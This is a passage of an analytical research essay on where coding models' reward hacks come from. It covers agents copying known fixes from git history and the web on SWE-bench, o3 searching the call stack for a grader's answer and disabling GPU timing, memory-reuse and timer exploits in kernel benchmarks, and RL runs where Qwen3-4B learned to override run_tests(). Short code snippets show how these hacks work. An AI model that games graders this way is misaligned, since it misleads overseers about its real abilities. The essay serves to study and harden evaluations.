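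The stars probably measure how many people enjoyed the joke. Socket's *volkswagen* lists four downloads of the JavaScript package in a week, against more than 15,000 stars. The download figure is recent, so it can't rule out heavier use in 2015, but no reports turned up of anyone using one of these packages to get failing code accepted. The packages would also be a clumsy way to deceive a colleague, because their names would normally appear in the project's list of dependencies.

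### Did models learn the trick from the joke?

pytest-vw is old enough to have been in o3's training data, since it had been public for more than nine years when METR described o3's stub in 2025. Like most of the models' hacks, it is written in Python, and as a pytest plugin it can change test reports just as a `conftest.py` file can. A developer who collected public code for pretraining could easily have included all five packages. A model wouldn't have to infer the idea from the code, because it is explicit in each package's name, description and documentation.

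A model wouldn't need the joke plugin pytest-vw to learn about the reporting hook, which was public before the plugin existed. In *how to access docstrings from pytest_report_teststatus or pytest_runtest_logreport*, Anton P (2012) described redefining the hook to add information to test reports. On 22 September 2015, two weeks before Bruhin's announcement, pytest's creator, krekel (2015), answered a question about the same hook in *(Help) How to replace __multicall__ with hookwrapper?* with a few lines of code that intercept each report and pass it on.

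Some legitimate plugins even change test outcomes. pytest-mh's *Changing Test Status* shows a hook that can mark a passing test as failed if a security log contains denied operations. A model that has seen code like this only has to swap "passed" and "failed" to produce the hack. Official pytest documentation and ordinary plugins must also make up far more of the training data than a Python joke with 134 stars.

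None of the model hacks described here checks for a CI server, which is the joke's oddest feature and one that a copy might have kept. Its absence is only weak evidence against copying, because a hack meant to make tests pass has no use for a check that lets them fail on other machines.

Newer models have a more direct source. Wang and colleagues explain the `conftest.py` exploit for SWE-bench in a public paper, and Golechha and colleagues suggest that documents about reward hacking may already be in pretraining data.

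The `conftest.py` trick belongs in the third of the four grades of precedent. The Volkswagen packages documented the mechanism and its purpose in 2015, but they are satire, not evidence that people cheated this way. People did give graders false results before the models did, as in two Lübeck submissions that printed their own grades. The false `fc` is a similar precedent for o3's stub and the shadowed modules, because in each case a fake replaced something the grader relied on. No precedent turned up for using `sitecustomize` against a grader, though the file itself is a standard part of Python.

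These hacks have different origins. In the experiments where researchers told models about the `conftest.py` trick, the researchers were the immediate source. A model that used it without being told would more likely have learned it from ordinary documentation than from the joke, though nothing rules the joke out. o3 fitted its stub to METR's evaluator during the task. The settings, start-up and module hacks are the most likely to have been discovered in RL, but as with `exit(0)`, it is unclear how often models used them when RL began.

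## Copying the fix from later commits in the repository

Most of the hacks described so far get bad code past a grader. An agent can also pass by copying correct code from a later commit in the repository, in which the project's developers fixed the same bug. The tests pass because the bug is fixed, and only the log of the agent's commands shows where the fix came from.

### How the answer ended up in the task

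SWE-bench turns old bug fixes into tasks. When developers fix a bug in a public project, they usually submit the change as a pull request, which the maintainers review and merge. SWE-bench's builders collected merged pull requests, along with the issues (bug reports) each one addressed, and kept only those that also changed the project's tests. The widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to the research group Epoch AI.

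The agent gets the issue and the project as it was before the fix was merged. The grader then runs hidden tests that fail without the fix, and other tests that check whether the agent broke anything that used to work.

The project comes with its history, which the version control program Git stores as a series of commits. A commit is a snapshot of the whole project, along with its author, a message and links to the commits before it. Branches and tags are names that point to particular commits. As *Coding or Cheating?* explains, moving or deleting a branch or tag doesn't delete any commits. A commit that no name leads to stays in the history until Git runs a clean-up, and by default the clean-up keeps recent ones.

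The obvious way to build a task is to download the project as it is today and go back to the commit before the fix. The files are then old, but the later commits are still on the disk:

```sh
git reset --hard 4f2a91c   # go back to the version with the bug
git log                    # list the commits up to that version
git log --all              # list the commits on every branch and tag
```

The second command lists nothing newer than the buggy version, but the third can list the fix, which `git show` then prints line by line. If the task's builder has deleted the newer branches and tags, an agent can still use `git fsck` to search Git's storage for leftover commits. To close the loophole, the builder has to remove those commits too.

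### Claude and the pytest bug

In 2025, Jacob Kahn reported the leak to the SWE-bench project in issue 465, titled "Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation". *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites two later reports of the same leak in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks.

In the best-known case, Claude 4 Sonnet had to fix a bug in pytest 5.2.4. It ran `git log --all` and found the commit that fixed the bug. Claude then wrote that later versions had already fixed it and that 5.2.4 needed the same change, which it made. It didn't try to hide what it had done, and a person maintaining an old release might have written much the same.

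SWE-bench's maintainers replied that they had code to hide later commits and had wrongly believed it was enough. They fixed the code and said the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs, though that estimate came from a quick preliminary search. One maintainer said that only more recent models seemed to be affected, perhaps because of reward hacking during post-training, the stage that includes RL.

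NIST also found few cases in its own SWE-bench Verified logs. In at least 0.1% of them, a model succeeded by cheating, and o3 was the only model NIST found using newer code to solve a task. Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits in some runs, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

### Cursor's audit

The numbers were much higher a year later. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer, had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at the model's maximum reasoning setting. The auditor saw the problem and the full log of each run, but not whether the run had passed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the auditor judged 63% of the successful runs to have retrieved the known fix.

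Most of this copying was from the public web, not from later commits. In 57% of all runs, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file online, while in 9% it searched the repository's history. SWE-bench's maintainers had repaired the history leak by the time Jain wrote, but Cursor's copies of the task environments were older than the repair.

Cursor then reran the tests after replacing each repository's history with a single commit and blocking internet access, except to sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The table shows the drops in percentage points on both benchmarks Cursor used.

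| Model and reasoning setting | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 0.3 | under 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 4.3 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 3.8 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 3.4 | not given |
| Composer 2.5 | 7.5 | 20.7 |

Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, so it has an interest in showing that their scores are inflated. But its own model's score dropped the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result more credible. GPT models' scores generally dropped less.

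Opus 4.8 copied far more often than it needed to. If 63% of its passes used a retrieved fix, it passed about 55% of all tasks that way, yet sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. Dan and colleagues report a similar pattern in another frontier model, which copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

The drop in score is also an inexact measure of copying. It might be too large, because sealing the environment also removes documentation and older commits that an agent could use honestly. But the package sites may still have offered newer versions of the same software, which NIST lists installing among the cheats it found, so the drop could also be too small.

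### Other measurements of the same models

In May 2026, the company Datacurve published an audit along with its DeepSWE benchmark. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each cheated in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. They used commands such as `git log --all` to find the merged fix and pasted it into their own solution. Most other models ignored the commit history.

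This is compatible with Cursor's result for Opus 4.6, whose score hardly fell in the sealed setting, because a model that copies a fix it could have written itself can still solve the task when it can't copy. Cursor's table shows that Opus 4.6 depended little on copying, but it doesn't measure how often the model copied. Supporting Jain's conclusion that newer models hack far more often would require auditing the older models' runs as well.

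*Coding or Cheating?* counted attempts to find the fix when it wasn't available. The study gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including Linux, with no network access and no later commits. Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway. Some searched Git's storage for leftover commits, then searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests. The only two tasks where no model looked for the fix were among the easiest. One was to correct an email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add a file type to a description.

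Opus 4.8 made almost no attempts in that study. The only behaviour flagged was a query about installed packages, which was sensible because the task was about a broken build. The study concludes that recent Claude models have overcome the earlier problem, but that seems too strong, since Cursor had found the same model copying in most of its successful runs. The set-ups differed in several ways. For example, the agents in *Coding or Cheating?* could only read files and propose a plan. The prompt may matter too, because Jain notes that hacking attempts increased when Cursor told the model to work without stopping.

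The newer Opus 5 also seems to look for fixes less often. Dan and colleagues ran it on 642 SWE-bench Pro tasks, most of them repaired, with the network open. It contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs (5%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in far more of its runs (57%), though again the conditions differed.

### What developers do with an existing fix

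Copying a later fix, as Claude did on pytest, would often be good work outside a benchmark. Someone who maintains an old release and hears about a bug should check whether it has already been fixed in a newer version. Git's `git cherry-pick` command copies a commit from one branch to another, and Linux kernel maintainers routinely add fixes from the main version to stable releases. An existing fix has usually been reviewed and used already. Writing a different one would take longer and make the two versions harder to maintain together.

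Developers also search a project's history for other reasons while fixing bugs. `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line, and `git bisect` helps find the commit that introduced a bug by repeatedly testing a version halfway between a good one and a bad one. *GitGoodBench* (Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov, 2025) calls version control operations critical to developers' work and criticises SWE-bench for overlooking them. I found no figures on how often developers look for an existing fix before writing their own.

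Copying an existing fix is ordinary in software maintenance, where the maintainer wants working software and doesn't care who wrote the change. But nobody needs a benchmark run to produce a second copy of a fix that pytest's developers merged years ago. The run is useful only for finding out whether the agent can work out the fix, and copying is a reward hack because it prevents that.

### Is it cheating if nobody forbade it?

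Some programmers who discussed the pytest case blamed the benchmark. One argued that a person who found the fix in a later commit would feel clever for using it, and that a test shouldn't contain its own answers. NIST, by contrast, judges by the evaluator's intent, so it counts copying the fix as cheating even if the prompt doesn't forbid it.

The disagreement is partly about two separate questions. A copied fix makes a score misleading as a measure of the ability to fix bugs, regardless of what the agent understood. Whether the agent misbehaved depends heavily on what it had been told. An agent with access to a repository and no instructions about its history has good reason to think it is allowed to read that history.

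Even the studies that call copying a hack disagree about where hacking begins. *Coding or Cheating?* treats `git log --all` as honest work because it is a routine command and an agent may come across later commits without looking for them. It counts a deliberate search for later commits as a mild hack, and digging through Git's storage for deleted ones as a serious one. Datacurve judged that agents were cheating in runs that used the same command, but in those runs the agent also copied the fix it found.

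In many of these cases, clear instructions settle whether the agent cheated. Endor Labs, a security company, tells agents in its benchmark prompt that their solution must come from their own reasoning, and lists "Inspecting git history to find patches or fixes" among the prohibited strategies. An agent that does this has broken a rule. *Coding or Cheating?* cites audits in which naming the forbidden sources reduced shortcut attempts, while disabling the network didn't eliminate them. Some agents therefore probably copy fixes because nobody has told them not to.

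When the prompt doesn't say whether the agent may look at later commits, the agent's written reasoning can help show what it was trying to do. In *Coding or Cheating?*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a timing bug in Linux. It reasoned that the task was part of a benchmark, that benchmark builders often copy a repository at the commit before the fix, and that the fix might still be there. It then searched for leftover commits, tried to reach the kernel's website, and looked for another copy of the source code. This is much closer to looking for an answer key than anything Claude wrote about pytest.

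GLM-5.3-Flash behaved more like a developer. It recalled that the bug in its task was already fixed in FFmpeg, the video software, and tried to download the current code. When that failed, it worked out a fix itself.

An attempt at concealment would be stronger evidence that an agent knowingly broke a rule. In one run by Dan and colleagues, Gemini disguised a request to a Go package server as traffic to the only address it was allowed to contact. Gemini may have been requesting a missing package rather than the fix, but the disguise is hard to explain as an ordinary developer's habit.

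A model that saw the real fix in its training data can also reproduce it from memory, without using Git. *Coding or Cheating?* counts this as honest, and Endor Labs points out that human developers also rely on things they have seen before. But a remembered fix is no better than a copied one as evidence that the model can work out a solution.

### Where the habit comes from

Models must have learned from human text what `git log --all` does and why someone would look for an existing fix, since manuals, tutorials and forum answers often cover both. It is harder to explain why a model would look for one when asked to write the fix itself, and why recent models seem to do this so much more often than those of 2025.

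A model may try to copy a fix even if it has never been rewarded for doing so. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding model that tried to retrieve fixes with `git log` and `git show` without being prompted. Throughout training, the researchers blocked these attempts and returned a warning. When they removed the block for a test, the model's score fell slightly. They think this happened because the model had never been able to practise, so its searches worked less well than ordinary debugging.

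Several developers saw models copy fixes from later commits during RL. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen3-32B tended to earn rewards by looking at later commits when the environments hadn't been cleaned. The researchers measured this by counting phrases such as `git log --all` in the model's logs, a count that would also include honest uses. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model used `git show` to retrieve the fix for a bug in Django, and on other tasks it copied the missing code from build files or a parallel source folder.

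Closing one route to the fix can lead a model to look for others. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next knew about the leak of later commits, but *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that many new hacks emerged in later stages of RL. Agents tried to reconnect the local repository to GitHub with `git remote add`, or to download the history with `git clone` or `curl`. These are all standard commands, so the agents found a new use for them rather than a new technique.

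The best evidence that RL increases copying comes from *The Verification Horizon*. In the same training tasks where tampering with expected test results was associated with a low pass rate, 72% of attempts that retrieved the solution passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved it. Agents searched the repository's history far more often, in 21% of attempts, but those attempts had a slightly below-average pass rate, presumably because the team had already removed the later commits. If agents look for answers mainly when a task is hard, retrieval helped more than the 72% pass rate suggests.

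The Qwen Team then compared two RL runs of Qwen-Turbo. In one, a monitor read the full log of each attempt and penalised suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original pull request. The other run had no such penalty. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | RL without the monitor | RL with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
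| Passes that triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passes that didn't | 40.2% | 60.5% |

Without the penalty, a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts as training went on, and the number of clean passes eventually fell sharply. So the reward also affected how well the model could solve tasks without shortcuts. But the same monitor gave the penalties and measured the result, so a model that had learned to evade it would be counted as passing cleanly. The monitor also covers shortcuts other than looking up the fix.

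RL doesn't seem to produce this habit when shortcuts aren't rewarded. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter model in an environment that blocked hacks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5% over successive rounds of training, while confirmed hacking attempts stayed at or below 3%. In most of those attempts, the model tried to weaken the tests. It is far smaller than the models in Cursor's study, so a larger model might have behaved differently.

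*Coding or Cheating?* argues that the models it tested learned to look for fixes in leaky RL environments. That would explain why they searched even when the repository contained no later commits. But the paper's author had no access to the models' training logs, and models that had learned the habit from developers might have searched the same way.

Better use of tools probably explains part of the rise since 2025. Finding a fix can take several steps, and Opus 4 sometimes reached later commits without finding the right one. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.8's score by 3.8 to 5.2 points at its three lower reasoning settings, and by 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. The model's training was the same at every setting, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps that longer runs give the agent more chances to search.

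Awareness of being tested can also lead an agent to search for an existing fix. One of Cursor's tasks involved a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, which was new enough to include the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent realised that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

Agents also copy fixes outside well-known benchmarks. Superconductor, a software company, tested agents on its own codebase and noticed that one of Composer 2.5's solutions looked suspiciously like the real fix. The agent had searched the pull requests, downloaded the latest version of the main branch, found the right commit and cherry-picked it. The agent could not have recognised a famous benchmark, but it may still have guessed that it was being tested.

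Copying a later fix therefore belongs in the first grade of precedent, ordinary programming practice. As a way to cheat a grader, its closest human parallel is the six cases in Lübeck where students' code called the teacher's solution. Models most likely learned the technique from human text, and given the Qwen runs, RL is the best-supported explanation for how often they use it. Without training logs for the Claude models, we can't tell whether RL also explains the rise there. If Opus 5 really looks for fixes less than Opus 4.8, greater skill and test awareness can't be the full explanation, and a change in training would be the more likely reason.

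## Reading the grader's stored answer and tampering with its clock

When a project's history contains no fix to copy, the grader may still contain the answer. Some graders compute the correct output just before running the submitted code and leave it in memory during the run. Code that copies this output gets the right answer, and it also scores better on speed if the grader rewards that, because reading an answer is much faster than computing it. A model can also tamper with the grader's timer.

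### A running total on a graphics processor

The best documented case comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The model has to write a fast kernel (a routine that runs on a GPU) to compute a prefix sum, or running total. For the input 3, 1, 4, the kernel should return 3, 4, 8.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* quotes METR's description of the scoring function, which the model can read. The function runs a reference solution on random inputs, runs the model's kernel, and checks that the outputs match. The less time the kernel takes, the better the score. A simplified grader of this kind looks like this:

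```python
expected = reference(x)

torch.cuda.synchronize()
start = time.time()
result = submission(x)
torch.cuda.synchronize()
elapsed = time.time() - start

assert torch.allclose(result, expected)
```

The grader needs the `synchronize` calls because a GPU works separately from the main processor. After starting a kernel, a Python program moves on to its next line while the GPU is still working. `synchronize` makes the program wait until the GPU has finished. Without the second call, the timer would measure how long it takes to start the kernel, not to run it.

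The correct output is already in `expected` when the submission starts. The grader doesn't pass it to the submission, but the submission can go and find it. While a function runs, Python keeps a record of the function that called it, the function that called that one, and so on. This record is the call stack, and it gives access to each function's local variables. Debuggers use it to show programmers what a program was doing when it crashed. The core of a search through it can be this short:

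```python
frame = sys._getframe()
while frame:
    for value in frame.f_locals.values():
        if looks_like_answer(value, x):
            return value
    frame = frame.f_back
```

o3's solution worked in four steps:

1. When the grader loaded the file, the code disabled `synchronize`.
2. When the grader called the kernel, the code searched the call stack for the reference output.
3. If it found the output, it returned it and did no work on the GPU.
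4. If it found nothing, it restored `synchronize`, ran a real kernel, waited for it to finish, and disabled `synchronize` again.

The grader then compared the reference output with itself. o3 described the plan in the code: "if we can see the pre-computed reference tensor we simply return it". According to METR, the solution appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

Disabling `synchronize` probably added little to that, because a lookup gives the GPU almost nothing to do. It would matter much more for a kernel that did real work, because the timer would stop while the GPU was still running.

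An earlier version of o3 went further on the same task. In its first attempt, it copied the reference output and called this a "cheating route" in a comment. The code crashed because of a type error, which o3 fixed on the next try. After further changes, it overwrote the time measurement. Overwriting the measurement lets a model report any time, whereas disabling `synchronize` only makes the timer miss some work.

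### How METR found the hacks

METR measured the 0.7% hacking rate on HCAST, its broad set of software tasks, using an earlier version of o3. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. METR saw similar behaviour in the released version of o3 and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1.

The two sets needed different search methods. RE-Bench scores have no fixed maximum, so METR looked for runs with implausibly high scores and read them. It found hacks in three groups of tasks, then read every o3 run in those groups. This revealed many more, because a lot of attempted hacks fail and so don't produce a high score. Most HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so cheating can't be identified from the score. For these, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the runs and flag suspicious ones, which people then checked.

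METR compared two methods of finding hacks, a search for high scores and an AI monitor, on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five hacks, but only two were caught by both methods. The search missed two and the monitor missed one. METR therefore warns that its counts may be serious underestimates.

This also affects the factor of 43. METR read every run in the worst parts of RE-Bench but checked HCAST only with a monitor it calls crude. The more thorough search may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the monitor would have had to miss nearly every hack on HCAST.

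### Did o3 work it out from the scoring code?

METR suggests that being able to see the scoring function prompted o3 to think of bypassing it, and the kernel case fits this well. o3's comments refer to the grader's calls to `synchronize`, including the one after the kernel returns. A model that couldn't see the code might have guessed that the grader made such calls, but it would have had less reason to plan around them.

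The call-stack search is weaker evidence that o3 invented the hack on the spot. Many graders keep the expected output in a local variable, so a search that recognises the right kind of value could work on many of them. A model could have learned this search in RL and reused it here with small changes. The earlier version of o3 also chose to copy the answer in its first attempt, before it had failed at anything, which looks more like an existing inclination than a last resort.

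Oddly, o3 called the grader "the Kaggle scorer". Kaggle hosts data science contests, and METR's task isn't one of them. The label may have come from the software around the model, or o3 may have associated the task with contests it had seen in training. Either way, o3 seems to have recognised a familiar type of problem as well as reading the code it was given.

Running the same tasks with the scoring function hidden would be a better test than comparing HCAST with RE-Bench. If seeing the function prompts models to hack, they should hack less often when it is hidden, and the remaining hacks should be the ones that work on many graders.

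### Knowing that the plan was wrong

When asked whether the call-stack lookup matched the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times. This wasn't its default answer, since on some other tasks it reliably answered that its hacks did match what the user wanted.

Recognising a cheat when asked doesn't prove that o3 recognised it while writing the code. The "cheating route" comment is better evidence, because the earlier version wrote it while solving the problem. OpenAI also ran METR's classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and gave METR the private reasoning for the 15 most suspicious, plus 10 chosen at random. In the cases METR examined, the private reasoning closely matched what o3 had written openly.

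Clearer instructions barely reduced the hacking. On a task to speed up a fine-tuning script, METR tried telling o3 to solve the problem as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, but o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs.

These results make it hard to explain the hacks as a misunderstanding. They suggest that training gave o3 a strong tendency to pursue a high score, but they don't show whether training also taught it the call-stack search. OpenAI gives o3's knowledge cutoff as June 2024, and the best-known earlier case became public in February 2025, so o3 is unlikely to have read about that case in pretraining.

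### The answer left in memory

That case involved the AI CUDA Engineer, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI. It combined language models with evolutionary search to write GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they avoided the correctness check. Sakana then admitted that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

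The exploit depended on how PyTorch reuses memory:

1. The grader ran the reference kernel, which left the correct answer in GPU memory.
2. PyTorch marked that memory as free but didn't erase it.
3. The submission asked for an empty block of memory for its own output, and PyTorch gave it the same block.
4. The submission's kernel did nothing, and the submission returned the block with the answer still in it.

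The whole solution can be a single line, `return torch.empty_like(x)`. This allocates memory of the right size without clearing it, as many legitimate kernels do to prepare their output. An ordinary bug could therefore produce the hack, because a kernel that never wrote its results would still pass and would run extremely fast, so an evolutionary search would keep it. This requires no knowledge of the grader, just as a GenProg variant needed none to delete its answer file. An ordinary bug would not, however, produce code that searches the call stack for the reference answer.

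Other Sakana kernels exploited weak tests. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) notes that on one problem, the right answer was always close enough to zero that a kernel could return all zeros and stay within the allowed error. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), Sakana's researchers later showed that cheating kernels could get fake speedups of 50 to 120 times on KernelBench, the benchmark their system had used.

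The memory trick has appeared in more than one system. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists it among the most common hacks on the benchmark. Graders still guard against it. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the grader keeps the reference output in memory until it has checked the submission, so PyTorch can't reuse that memory before then.

Models released since then could also have read about the memory trick. The *Hardening* paper collected 15 kernel exploits from public reports, including this one, to use as hints for an attacking model. If a 2026 model uses the trick, that is very weak evidence that the model discovered it independently.

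### Later and stranger versions

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, describes a wider range of timing hacks. The researchers ran AI agents on 235 kernel problems taken from real AI models, and their checks flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. Some agents replaced the function that reports elapsed time. Others moved the work to a background thread or to a separate GPU queue that the timer didn't measure.

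Some submissions computed the answer outside the period the grader timed. One kind returned an object that looked like a finished result but did the calculation only when the grader compared it with the right answer, after the clock had stopped. It used the same `__eq__` method as the always-equal objects but, unlike them, gave the right answer.

Another involved CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations so that a program can replay them quickly. The submission computed the correct answer while making the recording, but the recording was empty. The grader then timed replays that did nothing and found the correct answer still in place. The recording was empty because the code didn't specify which GPU queue one library should use. A programmer could easily make that mistake, though Lin and colleagues call the hack particularly sophisticated. Without the agent's reasoning, we can't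 tell whether it planned the empty recording or just kept a bug that scored well.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes two hacks as "novel". On a task about speeding up the training of a language model, Mythos moved all the relevant computation into a function that the grader called outside the timed part, so the timed part only had to look up the result. On a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and used it to train its forecasting model.

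Anthropic uses "novel" to mean that no earlier model had done this in these tests. Neither idea is new to people. Training on the test data is a well-known error in machine learning that researchers sometimes make by accident. Doing work before the clock starts is an obvious way to win a timed contest, and it is honest if the rules allow preparation.

The same report describes Mythos trying to get a lucky timing without tampering with the grader. After optimising some code, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473, about 1.4% lower, as "NEW BEST". Human researchers also pick out their best run, so I doubt this hack would be new to many of them.

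### People who cheated with answers and clocks

The six Lübeck cheats that called the teacher's solution had the same effect as o3's lookup, but the mechanism differed slightly. The students ran the reference code again, while o3 picked up the output that code had already produced. *Kevin* (2025) describes a closer match to the students. Its model, trained with RL on 180 kernel problems, sometimes copied the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel, until the researchers added rules to stop it.

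The programming contests that Mareš describes, where contestants' code shared memory with the grader, are closer to o3's method. Python makes the expected output easier to find, because the call stack leads straight to the grader's variables, but the weakness is the same. Mareš doesn't describe anyone searching a call stack for that output, and no record of it turned up elsewhere.

Security researchers knew that programs could read leftover GPU memory before Sakana's system did so. In January 2024, the firm Trail of Bits demonstrated LeftoverLocals, an attack in which one program read data that another had left in a GPU's local memory. The attack was meant to steal data rather than pass a test, and it used a different kind of GPU memory than Sakana's system did.

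The clock tampering works most like the old Linux trick in Forišek's survey, in which a program slept whenever the system checked what was running. Both that program and o3's disabled `synchronize` make a timer miss work that was done. METR's human baseliners occasionally did the same without any programming, by starting their clocks late. Overwriting the measured time is more like what the two Lübeck students did when they printed their own grades, since in both cases the cheater supplies the number that the grader was meant to produce.

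Hardware and software companies have also gamed benchmarks. In 2001, reviewers found that ATI's graphics driver looked for the game Quake III by name and lowered the image quality to make it run faster. In 2003, Futuremark, which makes the graphics test 3DMark03, reported that Nvidia's driver detected the test and left out parts of scenes that the test's fixed camera would never show. In 2024, the benchmark organisation SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had been tuned using advance knowledge of one of SPEC's benchmarks to improve the results.

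None of these companies read a stored answer or changed a clock, so their cheating resembles o3's hack only loosely. Nvidia's shortcut is closer to the kernels that stop calculating once the correctness check is over, because both skip work that the test doesn't check. Like the drivers' code and Volkswagen's cars, o3's code also looked for signs of a test. It cheated if it found them and otherwise did the job properly.

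The largest contests for writing GPU kernels started too late to provide a precedent. GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, runs them on a platform that launched in early March 2025, according to *KernelBot*. That was just after Sakana's admission.

Contestants can also use AI agents, so a hacked entry may not be a person's idea. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues studied three of these contests in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. Before they installed their detector, 3.45% of 141,800 submissions were hacked, some by manipulating the timer. Afterwards, 0.37% of 40,998 were hacked. The figures combine people and agents.

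In one case the agent's role is clear. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, an AI agent called Twinkle describes an entry that took first place on a GPU MODE leaderboard with a time of about 1,200 microseconds, compared with about 7,100 for second place. The entry had reused a cached answer and is no longer on the leaderboard. The developer who worked with the agent was as puzzled by the time as anyone else and had to ask how it was possible.

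### An old aim with an unusual method

Taking the grader's own answer is a known cheat, and making a timer miss some of the work has at least been demonstrated. Searching the call stack and replacing a function are ordinary programming techniques. But no precedent turned up for searching the call stack to get a grader's answer, or for combining that search with a disabled GPU timer. o3's full solution therefore falls in the fourth grade, although its parts are all familiar. Sakana's memory reuse belongs in the third, because people had demonstrated the weakness but apparently hadn't used it to pass a test.

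The combination took some skill, but a programmer who knew Python and GPU timing well could have come up with it. The models' speed is more notable. The earlier version of o3 started with the cheat and needed only one more try to get it working. We have no record of how long a person would take, so the size of the models' speed advantage is unknown.

o3 most likely learned the techniques from human code and fitted them to METR's grader during the task. RL probably made it more willing to do so, and it may have taught it the stack search as well. Sakana's exploit needs no such explanation, since a search that keeps whatever runs fastest could have found it through a kernel that simply failed to write its answer.

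## What training experiments show about where the hacks come from

Only OpenAI's training logs could settle whether RL taught o3 to search the call stack. But outsiders can train open models on tasks with known loopholes and record when each hack first appears. Several groups have done this, and their results vary considerably between models.

### How many attempts it takes to try a hack

Suppose a model tries a certain hack with probability $p$ on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it tries the hack at least once in $n$ attempts is

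$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has a $p = 0.0009$ chance of trying a hack on each attempt, or about one in 1,100, the chance that it tries the hack at least once in 5,000 attempts is about 99%. With $p = 0.000001$, that chance is about 0.5%. At 256 attempts per step, 5,000 attempts take about 20 steps. Even after 400 steps, the chance that the model has tried the one-in-a-million hack is only about 10%.

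A check before training can miss a rare hack that later appears many times during training. If a model never uses the hack in 5,000 samples, the true rate of use could still be as high as about 0.06% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a 400-step run with 256 attempts per step could include about 60 attempts that use the hack. A claim that a model never used a hack before RL means little without the number of samples.

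The formula treats $p$ as fixed, but RL changes it from the first update. Training could make a hack more likely before the model has tried it, for example by rewarding a related habit, or less likely by making honest solutions more common.

### A hack that began at 0.09%

The rate of 0.0009 is a real measurement, from experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The tasks were puzzles from the programming site LeetCode. The prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but it didn't show that function. If the submission defined a function with the same name, this replaced the real tests. For a leap-year task, this submission would pass:

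```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return True

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The word `pass` tells Python to do nothing, so the grader calls the function, sees no error and awards full marks.

Before RL, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of cases. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it hacked in about 79% of cases. In another 14%, it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct. The same training without the loophole produced almost no hacking.

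In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a later version of the experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. On the standard problems, about 20% of the model's attempts were correct at the start, and hacks came to outnumber correct answers in all ten runs. On an easier set, where 49% of attempts were correct at the start, this happened in only six, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. A hack has less of an advantage over honest solutions when they often pass too.

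It is less clear what tendencies the model had before RL. A programmer who reads that something will call `run_tests()` might reasonably write that function, so the 0.09% could reflect a habit of writing tests, which RL then turned into a hack. Some of the model's functions look more like bad tests than sabotage, because they printed results without checking them or compared the model's wrong answers with themselves. A more detailed prompt, meant to rule out a misunderstanding, reduced the hacking rate to about 21% in a single run, so confusion may explain part of the behaviour. Wong and colleagues list distinguishing behaviours seeded by earlier training from entirely new ones as an open problem.

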